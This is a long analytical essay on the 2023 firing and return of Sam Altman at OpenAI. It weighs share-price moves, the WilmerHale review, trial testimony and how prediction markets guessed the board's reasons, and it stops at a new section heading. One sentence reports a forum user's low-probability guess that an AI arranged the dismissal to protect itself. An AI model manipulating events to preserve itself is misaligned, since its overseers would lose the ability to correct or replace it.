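Friday's 1.7% fall to $369.85 is a poor measure of how the shares reacted to the news. It implies that they had closed on Thursday at about $376. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, reported that they dropped from $373 to $367 within minutes of the news. They had therefore already lost about $3 before the news became public, and they recovered almost $3 of the later drop by the close. The net fall from just before the news to the end of the day was about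 0.8%.

Monday's gain should also be discounted for the wider rise in technology stocks. Nvidia rose 2.25% that day to a record of its own, and NBC Philadelphia described the market as led by excitement over technology stocks. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Shares Hit Record High Amid Tumult Around OpenAI* listed smaller AI companies that were up in midday trading, including C3.ai by nearly 8% and Palantir by 4.7%. Some of that enthusiasm may have come from the OpenAI news, since investors seemed reassured about AI in general, but the raw price changes don't show how much.

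Economists deal with this through an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the wider market, work out the return it would have had on the day without the news, and subtract that from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual drift. If the market alone would have lifted Microsoft by 1% on Monday, the news could account for only about one percentage point of the 2.05% rise. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Altman's dismissal. The closest work, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), examines how share prices moved after two Chinese AI models came out. Its figures are "unadjusted event-window returns, not estimates of causal effects", because other important news fell on the same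 days. The choice of days also matters. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, so a study of the release day alone would have missed most of the reaction.

Even a perfect event study would measure changes in Microsoft's value, not what was happening inside OpenAI. Let *p* be the chance of Altman's return, and let *R* and *N* be Microsoft's value with and without it. The shares are then worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*N*, and a change in *p* moves them only in proportion to *R* − *N*. Axios had argued that week that Microsoft would like either outcome. If so, *R* and *N* were close, and *p* could swing from 10% to 90% with little effect on the share price. Microsoft's shares reached their record on a day when traders put the chance of Altman's return at 50% or less. By Jones's account, OpenAI looked like "an empty shell" that Monday and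 a sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation was effectively dead, while Microsoft had gained $63 billion in value since Friday's close.

Altman's cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, had no such cushion, and its price swung with Altman's prospects. Weiss reported a fall from about $2.04 to $1.84 after the dismissal, a rise to $2.54 on Sunday while the board considered taking him back, and a drop to $2.29 by Monday morning, once Shear had the job. Each move went in the direction the news would suggest, but on Monday morning, when Altman seemed to have lost OpenAI for good, the token was still 12% above its price before news of the dismissal. Buyers may have thought that Altman would now have more time for Worldcoin. They may also have been joining a wider rally, since CoinDesk noted that AI-themed tokens rose that weekend after Musk announced that X, his social network, held a stake in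 his AI company, xAI.

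## What is now known about why the board acted?

Most accounts agree that the four directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, though the accounts differ in how harshly they judge him. The evidence came out over two and a half years, from a terse statement in November 2023 to courtroom testimony in May 2026. Guesses about the board's motives therefore took much longer to check than bets on Altman's return, which anyone could check within days.

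### The first week's explanations

In OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal, the directors wrote that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". Their complaint was therefore about supervising the company, not about a particular product or deal. The statement is good evidence of what the directors thought, since they had made the decision the day before, but they gave no examples that would help readers judge whether they were right.

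Two accounts followed from people who had not taken part in the decision. In a leaked memo to staff, Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and the company's safety practices as reasons. Then, when Shear took over as interim chief executive, he posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had presumably heard the directors' reasons when they hired him, but he also promised to investigate Altman's exit, so he can't have thought the matter was clear.

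According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella told the jury that he asked the directors about the specifics of their decision but couldn't get clear answers. He came away thinking that "jealousies" might have played a part. The directors may have been vague because they had no single incident to point to. Sutskever later described his case against Altman as built from "a large number of small pieces of evidence", which is hard to explain in a phone call.

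### The WilmerHale review

Lawyers from WilmerHale were the first investigators with access to OpenAI's internal documents. Taylor and Summers, the two newcomers on the board that took Altman back, chose the firm after interviewing several, according to an update Taylor added to his and Altman's announcement. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, which partly supported each side.

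The lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust. They ruled out worries about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers or business partners. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But they faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. The most important finding for Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

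These findings are compatible. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts but is seldom obliged to, so "did not mandate removal" leaves open whether dismissing Altman was reasonable. The summary also leaves open whether Altman had in fact misled the board, which was the question most outsiders were asking. The finding that the directors described their reasons accurately means that they were sincere, but they could still have been mistaken.

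The review draws on the broadest evidence of any account, but the public has seen only the client's summary of it. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI released no written report, although many employees had expected one. Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the agreement that restored Altman. That alone doesn't show bias. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he also said he was too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it.

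### Toner's interview and Sutskever's memo

Toner was the first director to give a detailed public account, in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release or that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied supporting screenshots. Listeners had some reason for caution, because Toner was not under oath and was defending a decision over which she had lost her seat.

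Two books published in 2025, Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, used interviews with insiders to fill in dates and names. Much of that detail came from people who would not speak publicly. Sworn evidence began with Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him to prepare the 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

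The same deposition exposed the memo's main weakness, its reliance on Murati for much of its content as well as the screenshots. Sutskever had written that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. His claim that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe also came from Murati, and he never asked Brockman about it.

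In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors speak to several other employees. He testified that he had not spoken to those employees and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. This supports WilmerHale's finding that the board did not conduct a full inquiry. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

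Some of the memo came from Sutskever's firsthand experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also had little financial reason to hurt OpenAI, because he still held a stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

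In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had obtained memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's memos matter because he had left OpenAI before the crisis. But he runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and his complaints don't show what the four directors had in mind when they voted.

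### The testimony of May 2026

At the trial, jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley and heard from Sutskever and Altman in person. Toner gave the most direct answer on motive, saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

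McCauley's account was close to Toner's. She described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, and of a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. The two women's agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if they had reached their views separately. They had worked through the decision together, and Toner's words "a phrase we used" suggest that they had settled on a common description.

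Murati had less reason to defend the dismissal, because she had opposed it and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her objecting to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had undermined her, had at times deceived her and was "creating chaos". (Bloomberg reports that the last remark was about Musk, probably by mistake, since Musk had left the board before she joined OpenAI's leadership.) She called her criticism "completely management related". Her testimony therefore supports the directors' account of Altman's conduct but weakens their case for firing him.

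Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributing the trouble to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. He described his removal as an "incredible betrayal". Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reports that Altman recalled telling the directors that even if their minds were made up, "this is a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop.

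On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth. "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," he answered, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone under oath would have to say the same, so the answer is weak evidence against him. His denial that he was trying to deceive the directors concerns only his intentions, and does not rule out that he told them things that were untrue.

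Sutskever testified that he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, though Altman's supporters could point to the change of sides as a sign that the case against Altman had collapsed. Sutskever confirmed under oath in 2026 that he had written the memo, including its accusation of lying. He had misjudged the staff, saying in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

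### How well the specific allegations hold up

A general charge of dishonesty depends on its examples, and the table sorts the main ones by the quality of the evidence. "Established" means that firsthand witnesses or records agree on the basic fact, even if people still dispute what it shows about Altman.

| Allegation | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Sworn testimony from Toner and Zilis, both directors at the time | Established; the reason for his silence is disputed |
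| Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund without the directors' knowledge | Toner's interview; Hagey's reporting | Ownership established; he said he gained nothing from it |
| Altman told the board that a safety committee had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Hagey's reporting; Toner's interview, in general terms | Plausible; whether it was an error or a lie is unknown |
| Altman did not inform the directors of a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in India without the committee's consent | Hagey's reporting | Plausible; what he knew at the time is unclear |
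| Altman wrongly told Murati that a new model could skip a safety review | Murati's sworn testimony | One firsthand witness; Altman's intent is disputed |
| Altman misled a director about McCauley's view on removing Toner | McCauley's sworn testimony | Supported; the exact conversation is unclear |
| Altman told executives contradictory things | Sworn testimony from Murati and Sutskever | Established as their experience; deceit is disputed |

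The ChatGPT example is the best supported. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she described this as part of a broader pattern of secrecy. Zilis, who was also on the board in November 2022, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to them. Jurors might have discounted Zilis's testimony on its own because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner has no such ties to Musk.

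It is less clear how bad the omission was. ChatGPT ran on a version of technology that OpenAI had already made available to developers, and the company presented it as a research preview, so Altman may not have thought it needed the board's attention. Toner said she wasn't surprised to be left out, because she was used to the board not being well informed. That complaint is more serious than the missed announcement because it concerns how the company normally treated the board that was supposed to oversee it.

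The details of the next three allegations come mostly from *The Optimist*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Hagey's account, dates the statement about the three "somewhat controversial" GPT-4 features to the winter of 2022. OpenAI ran the committee jointly with Microsoft, and Toner later found out that it had approved only one of the features. The fund was worth $175 million. In the Indian case, Microsoft had gone ahead without approval, and the directors' complaint against Altman was that he hadn't told them.

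The attempt to remove Toner followed her October 2023 paper. Sutskever, who discussed the idea with Altman, thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. Wanting to remove a director is not misconduct in itself, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman lied to another director about McCauley's own intentions towards Toner. If he did, the directors discovered the lie by comparing notes, which would have been more persuasive than a complaint from an unhappy executive.

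The allegation about the skipped review bears most directly on safety, and it is easy to overcount the evidence for it. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one model did not need the board's review. Futurism's *Under Oath* singles this out as the most striking part of her deposition. Murati checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

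Sutskever's memo has a section on the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, the model Altman announced at the November developer conference. Every screenshot in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon, so the memo doesn't independently support the testimony about what Altman told her. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but later realised that he hadn't known.

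Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Their governance expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyers would prove their version of the facts, so his opinion is not evidence for it. A false statement about whether a model needs a review would be serious, but it would not show that the model went without one.

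### How far safety entered

The evidence is mostly against the idea that Altman's dismissal was "about safety", if that means the directors thought a particular system was too dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale's lawyers all denied this, and the directors who later testified described a pattern of behaviour without naming a dangerous model as the cause.

Or they may mean that the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety, for which the evidence is much stronger. Toner has complained since 2024 of inaccurate accounts of safety processes, and several of the disputed statements concerned safety approvals. In Hagey's account and Murati's testimony, the concern was more about whether Altman had correctly described the safety checks than about what the company had built.

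This distinction explains most of the apparent conflict between WilmerHale's summary and the later testimony. A director with no view on whether GPT-4 Turbo is dangerous could still be alarmed to hear that the chief executive had misreported a safety review. Some conflict remains, because the summary rules out "concerns regarding product safety or security" as a cause, and many people would count a false report about safety approvals as such a concern. Without the full findings, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers considered those episodes and thought them minor, or counted them as part of the loss of trust.

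Candour mattered more at OpenAI than it would at most companies because the directors had few other ways to judge risk. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so no clear-cut test can show whether one is safe. She said the methods of OpenAI's own safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Part-time directors in that position depend on what the chief executive chooses to report. McCauley said the board increasingly doubted its oversight of the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever also told the jury he worried that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely.

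OpenAI's lawyers hinted at a different motive, sympathy for Anthropic. One of them, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever in 2025 and brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with family ties to Anthropic's founders. She also brought up Toner's article criticising OpenAI, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever described a proposal, made on the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had made the first approach. He recalled that Toner supported the merger most among the directors and said that none of the others were unsupportive. He also confirmed that Toner had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

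These facts suggest that some directors would have accepted drastic outcomes for the sake of OpenAI's mission, but they are weak evidence of why those directors dismissed Altman. The talks began after the vote and lasted only "extremely briefly", ending when Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever had started the process by approaching Toner, and it would have failed without his vote. He was "very unhappy" about the idea of handing OpenAI to Anthropic, so it can't explain why he voted as he did. A general worry about how OpenAI handled safety may have influenced Toner's and McCauley's votes.

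The board departures of 2023 can also explain the timing without any alarming discovery, since they left Sutskever with the kind of board he had been waiting for. The quarrel over Toner's paper and the GPT-4 Turbo episode were recent when the directors voted. Either may have hardened their views, but nobody has shown that either was decisive.

It is still unknown how much weight each director gave to each complaint, or whether Altman knew that his disputed statements were false when he made them. The jury's verdict did not settle either question because Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and those claims did not require the jurors to decide whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

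## Did the "why" markets and the commentators find the reasons?

By December 4, 2023, seventeen days after the dismissal, Manifold's traders largely agreed that the board had fired Altman for manipulating the directors in an attempt to get rid of Toner. McCauley's later testimony supports the claim that Altman misled a director on that subject. But the directors described a pattern of behaviour that included this episode, which the traders had treated as the whole explanation.

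### An open list of answers

The largest "why" market, which had attracted 1.7 million mana according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, let any user add an answer. This was probably Sophia Wisdom's market, which posters on the forum LessWrong called the largest by far. Users often repeated existing answers without checking, or added ones that barely differed, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". People shared the resulting chart as a joke about how crazy OpenAI had become. Alexander thought it showed only how hard it is to design a market on a "why" question.

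Duplicates make prices hard to read, because traders who believe the same story may spread their bets over several versions of it. The payout rule caused a deeper problem. The creator had promised to resolve every true answer as "yes", so the price of an answer was roughly the chance that the creator would eventually call it true. Broad statements are safer bets than narrow ones under that rule:

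P(the reprimand of Toner was a reason) ≤ P(the dispute over Toner was a reason) ≤ P(Altman's dealings with the board were a reason)

Anyone writing a new answer therefore did best by making it as vague as possible. One user copied the board's own words, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", and the creator disqualified the answer. The decision was sensible in one way, because the answer was almost certain to pay out and added no new information. But WilmerHale later found that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons, so the creator may have thrown out the best-supported answer anyone submitted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, also read the board's phrase literally, writing in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that "they meant, shockingly, that Sam was not consistently candid".

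The list became clearer over time, either because the creator stepped in or because traders settled on a few answers. By December 4, four of the top five answers were slightly different wordings of the Toner story, and the other was "we won't know."

### Fixed answers that share one payout

Alexander preferred a rival market on the same question. Its creator had listed a few mutually exclusive answers, with payouts that had to total 100%. As Alexander understood the rule, a creator who thought the dismissal was 90% about an attempt to oust a director and 10% about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work) could pay out 90% on the first answer and 10% on the second. Everyone with a large position was betting on the first answer.

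This design removes duplicates and doesn't reward vague answers, but its prices are ambiguous in another way. The fair price of an answer is the expected share of credit the creator will give it. A price of 60% could mean that traders were certain the episode was 60% of the reason, or that they saw a 60% chance it was the entire reason and a 40% chance it was irrelevant.

The creator also has to divide a decision by four people into percentages, which the directors themselves might not be able to do. A fixed list of reasons also becomes outdated. In 2025, Hagey reported that Altman had misinformed Murati about a safety review, and this could plausibly go under safety, dishonesty or "Other". Alexander warned that the market is worthless if too much of the truth ends up in "Other".

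Both markets were still open when Alexander wrote, so he was describing prices, not resolutions. Even a resolution would not be an independent check, because it is decided by a Manifold user who has been reading the same news as the traders.

### Rules that were hard to apply

Some narrower markets depended just as heavily on interpretation. Users had listed various allegations about Altman's private conduct, and one Manifold market was on whether information would emerge by mid-2024 that the board had removed him over "personal, non-AI issues". None of the directors' later accounts gives such an issue as the reason, but the rules still left room for dispute. Using his influence to get "someone fired" counted as "yes", while keeping secrets at work to manipulate the board counted as "no". An attempt to remove Toner by misleading other directors arguably fits both descriptions.

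Users were arguing about this market in March 2024, when OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings. One of them gave the rules and the argument to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and posted the reply as *AI Evaluation* (2024). Claude put the chance of a "no" resolution at 80%. It discussed the clause about manipulation at length and overlooked the one about getting someone fired.

In another market, traders had to guess whom the creator would poll. Manifold's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* drew 526 traders and at one point stood at 20%. Its creator planned to poll people he considered trustworthy on the question, and mentioned one possible group. A trader who had just sold a large "no" holding wrote that they didn't know who would be in the poll.

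Polymarket handled motive differently, by requiring proof. One of its contracts, recorded in Struct's *Was Sam Altman fired due to data leak/privacy issue?* (2023), paid out only if "definitive evidence" appeared by November 30 that such an issue was at least part of the reason. It attracted 29 traders and about $68,000 in trading. That rule is easier to apply than a creator's overall impression, but it changes what the price means:

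price ≈ P(the theory is true) × P(proof appears by the deadline, if it is true)

A price of 2 cents could reflect a theory with a 2% chance of being true that, if true, was certain to be proved in time. It could also reflect a theory with a 20% chance of being true and, if true, a 10% chance of being proved in time. "Yes" traded between 0.1 and 2.2 cents near the end, when the price was bound to be low because OpenAI was saying almost nothing and the deadline was close. A contract with the same wording on the board's real reasons might have failed too, because the sworn evidence took two years to arrive.

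The same caution applies to the contract on whether Altman would face criminal charges by the end of the month, which CoinDesk quoted at 1 cent on November 20. The forecast was excellent, but prosecutors seldom charge anyone within two weeks of a dismissal, so even a trader who strongly suspected a crime could have thought 1 cent was a fair price.

### From AI safety to Toner

Within a day of the news, a blogger who had looked through Manifold's markets wrote that AI risk seemed to be the best guess at the reason, though nobody knew which side anyone was on. The traders didn't initially focus on Toner.

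That guess reflected the first reports, many of which users collected in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The Information reported that the dismissal "followed" arguments among employees about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted that, according to her sources, Altman's push for profit and speed had been at odds with the nonprofit's caution. That explanation was only partly right. Swisher also correctly reported that Sutskever was at the centre of events and had won the board over, but she wrongly bet that Altman would have a new company by Monday.

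The New York Times report of November 21 on Altman's reprimand of Toner and the discussions about removing her probably changed the traders' view. Some readers immediately took it to explain everything. The board was evenly split and the two sides had been unable to agree on new directors, so removing Toner would have let Altman's side choose them. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that one conflict "seems to have been the main catalyst".

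Traders were more careful at first. Manifold soon listed an answer, based on the Times report, that Altman had tried to compromise the directors' independence by emailing staff about the reprimand. It stood at 23% as "a significant factor" when a forum commenter checked. The commenter found the theory plausible as a motive but thought it fitted the board's statement poorly, because openly criticising a director to colleagues isn't a lack of candour.

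That was a good objection, and later reporting answered it. At the start of December, The New Yorker published an account of directors comparing notes and concluding that Altman had misrepresented their views on removing Toner. The episode now involved deception, which was the board's complaint. By December 4, the leading answers on Manifold were that Altman had manipulated the directors, not just reprimanded one of them. The surviving prices don't show how much each article moved the market, but the order of events suggests that traders were mostly following the press.

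They also reflected only what the press had reported by then. Within about a week, Time, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post had reported that senior employees took complaints about Altman's management to the board. These complaints were apparently separate from the quarrel over Toner, and much closer to the pattern directors described under oath. A trader who was confident of the Toner explanation on December 4 had good reason to be less confident by December 10.

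### Q∗

Traders did disagree with a prominent news report in one case. Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers warned the board about a possible breakthrough in a secret project called Q∗. Hetzner (2023) summarised the story for Fortune on November 23 in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, placing the warning "right before Altman was fired", which gives only the order of events. By December 4, Alexander was attributing to Reuters the causal claim that the breakthrough had precipitated the firing. He read several markets as showing that traders thought Q∗ was real but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the dismissal.

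Users had helpfully separated these questions. Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q∗ real?* required that the model in the Reuters article exist and have at least some of the reported ability, but it did not have to be a great advance or a cause of the firing. *Does OpenAI's Q∗ 'breakthrough' represent a significant advance in AI capabilities?*, also on Manifold, did not require a link to the firing either. Its creator gave GPT-3, GPT-4 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as examples of advances that would count, but admitted that the standard was "pretty fuzzy".

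On the firing, traders still look right. Neither the directors' testimony nor WilmerHale's summary gives Q∗ as a reason.

Their doubts about the breakthrough have held up less well. Reuters reported in July 2024 that a reasoning project code-named Strawberry had previously been called Q∗. That September OpenAI released o1, the model Strawberry produced, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's later reasoning models built on the same approach. If Reuters was right about the name, Q∗ was an early form of one of the largest advances since GPT-4. In November 2023, though, the public evidence was that Q∗ could solve some grade-school mathematics problems, so a low price was reasonable.

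The renaming also made it harder to resolve markets about Q∗. Manifold's *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q∗ Algorithm in 2024*, which had 27 traders, resolved "no" on January 1, after o1 had been available in ChatGPT for more than three months. The creator may have wanted public confirmation that o1 used Q∗. A trader who correctly predicted what Q∗ would become could still have lost the bet.

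Traders did less well by doubting the press on another rumour, almost certainly the one about a merger with Anthropic. Alexander wrote that they seemed to think OpenAI's board hadn't tried it. Sutskever later testified that the directors had discussed a merger, which suggests the traders were too sceptical.

### Forum threads, bloggers and viral posts

The most careful running account came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long weekly summaries of AI news. His *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (November 22, 2023) described a fight over control of the company, probably triggered by Altman's move against Toner. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody outside knew the board's motives. He guessed that the directors had many small reasons to distrust Altman and no single damning one, and that they kept quiet because readers judge a list of ten examples by the weakest. Sutskever later described his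 evidence in much the same way, as a large number of small pieces.

In the post, Mowshowitz inferred the right kind of problem, but mostly from different examples than the ones Toner later gave. His long list of possible grievances included Altman's fundraising for a chip company, his plans for a hardware device, price cuts and lobbying on European AI law. It did not include Toner's two most concrete complaints, about the startup fund and about ChatGPT. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the ChatGPT complaint in its headline: "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

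In *OpenAI #12* in 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Hagey's reporting had confirmed his story, and called the idea that the dismissal was about AI safety a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. This goes a little too far, because his original post had given real weight to the directors' wish for caution and to reports that Sutskever thought Altman was moving too fast. Several of the falsehoods he cited from Hagey also concerned safety reviews, so they are hard to separate entirely from safety. His claim that the directors were not trying to destroy OpenAI is better supported.

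Readers improved on Mowshowitz's account in places. One commenter objected that the New York Times had implied but never stated that the quarrel over Toner's paper started the crisis, and that his account depended on this implication. That is still the best criticism of the traders' consensus. Another guessed that the directors had acted in secret because they feared Altman would change one director's mind. Sutskever's testimony supports this almost exactly. A third was "certain" that the board had earlier threatened to fire Altman unless he changed his behavior. Another reader asked what the certainty was based on. WilmerHale's finding that the directors never let Altman respond to their concerns counts against the claim.

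The LessWrong thread, written in the first hours, was less tidy. Its users suggested undisclosed financial interests, securities fraud, and a decision to let customers build their own versions of ChatGPT. One suggested that an AI had arranged the dismissal to protect itself, but gave this a low probability. The thread stood out for how quickly people tested these ideas. Someone pointed out that OpenAI had issued no public securities, which made securities fraud an unlikely charge. Someone else linked to an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be close to events, and a reader who checked the account's other comments was sceptical.

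A popular theory online was that effective altruists had staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, reported that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Many people who repeated Armstrong's post presumably left out the "if". Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, though his headline was less cautious.

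Commentators could have checked the theory that week by counting votes. Removing Altman took four, and only two came from directors with known ties to the movement. The other two came from Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever was not clearly a member, and the LessWrong thread noted that D'Angelo had recently recommended an article about the unintended consequences of trying to pause AI research. Both men had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but so had Altman, so the signatures couldn't explain why they voted against him.

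Effective altruists disagreed about the news. In the *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* thread on the movement's forum, one user welcomed the firing, provided the board had acted because Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction. Another called that view short-sighted and said the board had behaved grossly unprofessionally. Neither seems to have known more than anyone else about why the board fired him.

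Viral explanations also tended to combine too many claims. Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?* concerned a Reddit comment which said that the directors had made a reasonable tactical decision and come out as the main winners. The market stood at 26% with 18 traders. One trader thought the story might be right except for the directors winning, and asked whether to bet "yes" or "no". The creator replied that it would depend on which points were wrong and how.

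This habit continued even after sworn evidence was available. Mowshowitz's *Ilya's Testimony* (2025) quotes a social media summary of Sutskever's deposition, according to which he "plotted over a year with Mira to remove Sam". Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman, but under questioning Sutskever objected even to the word "planning".

### Whether the traders were partly right

The table sets the main theories against the evidence now available. Where no reliable price survives, it gives a prominent proponent.

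| Theory | Price or proponent | Date | Verdict on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret AGI or Q∗ | Reuters' sources; Manifold traders doubted any link | By November 23; December 4 | Unsupported as a reason, though Q∗ was probably important |
| Criminal conduct | 1¢ on Polymarket for charges by November 30 | November 20 | Unsupported |
| Data leak or privacy problem | 0.1–2.2¢ on Polymarket | Late November | Unsupported |
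| Dispute over safety or speed | Swisher's sources | November 17–18 | Mostly wrong, but the directors did distrust what Altman told them about safety checks |
| Effective-altruist coup | Armstrong, conditionally | By November 20 | Unsupported; explains at most two of the four votes |
| Attempt to remove Toner | 23% on Manifold for the reprimand; later the leading explanation | After November 21; December 4 | A real episode, and one reason among several |
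| General dishonesty | The board's own statement; disqualified as an answer on Manifold | November 17 | Best supported, though Altman denies intending to deceive |

"Partly right" is a fair description of the traders' consensus, but whether they deserved to profit from it depends on which market they had used. Take someone who paid 80 for the Toner explanation in both markets, on contracts worth up to 100. In the open market the episode only had to be a true reason, so a creator who accepted the directors' testimony would pay 100, for a profit of 20. In the market with exclusive answers, the creator would have to divide the credit. If the attempt to remove Toner got 30% of it, the contract would pay 30, and the same belief would lose 50. (The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right figure.)

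The second result seems closer to what the traders deserved, because the Toner episode explains too little of Altman's removal. Sutskever, whose vote the board needed, had been considering the removal long before Toner's paper came out, and a quarrel in which he partly sympathised with Altman can't be his main reason. The episode may have affected the timing, and it may have given the other directors an example of misleading conduct that they could check for themselves. That makes it part of the answer, but traders were much more confident in it than this justifies.

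## How did forecasts fare in later upheavals at AI companies?

While Manifold's traders were settling on the Toner story, they were also betting on Sutskever's future. On December 4, 2023, Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that they expected Sutskever to stay at OpenAI but not to keep leading Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up that July to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Alexander found this combination confusing. On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days.

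Whether traders were wrong about Sutskever depends on the contract's deadline, which Alexander didn't give. Someone who thinks a person has an even chance of leaving within a year should put the chance of them leaving in the next month at just under 6%. Predicting that Sutskever would stay was therefore a good forecast if the contract ran to the new year, but a bad one if it ran to the end of 2024.

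Sutskever's departure, like Altman's dismissal, was unscheduled, so outsiders had no date on which to expect a decision. Other upheavals have a date, or at least a deadline. Traders did better on a trial, the one big scheduled event with a well-recorded price, than on the unscheduled events, though having a date was only part of the reason.

### The safety departures of May 2024

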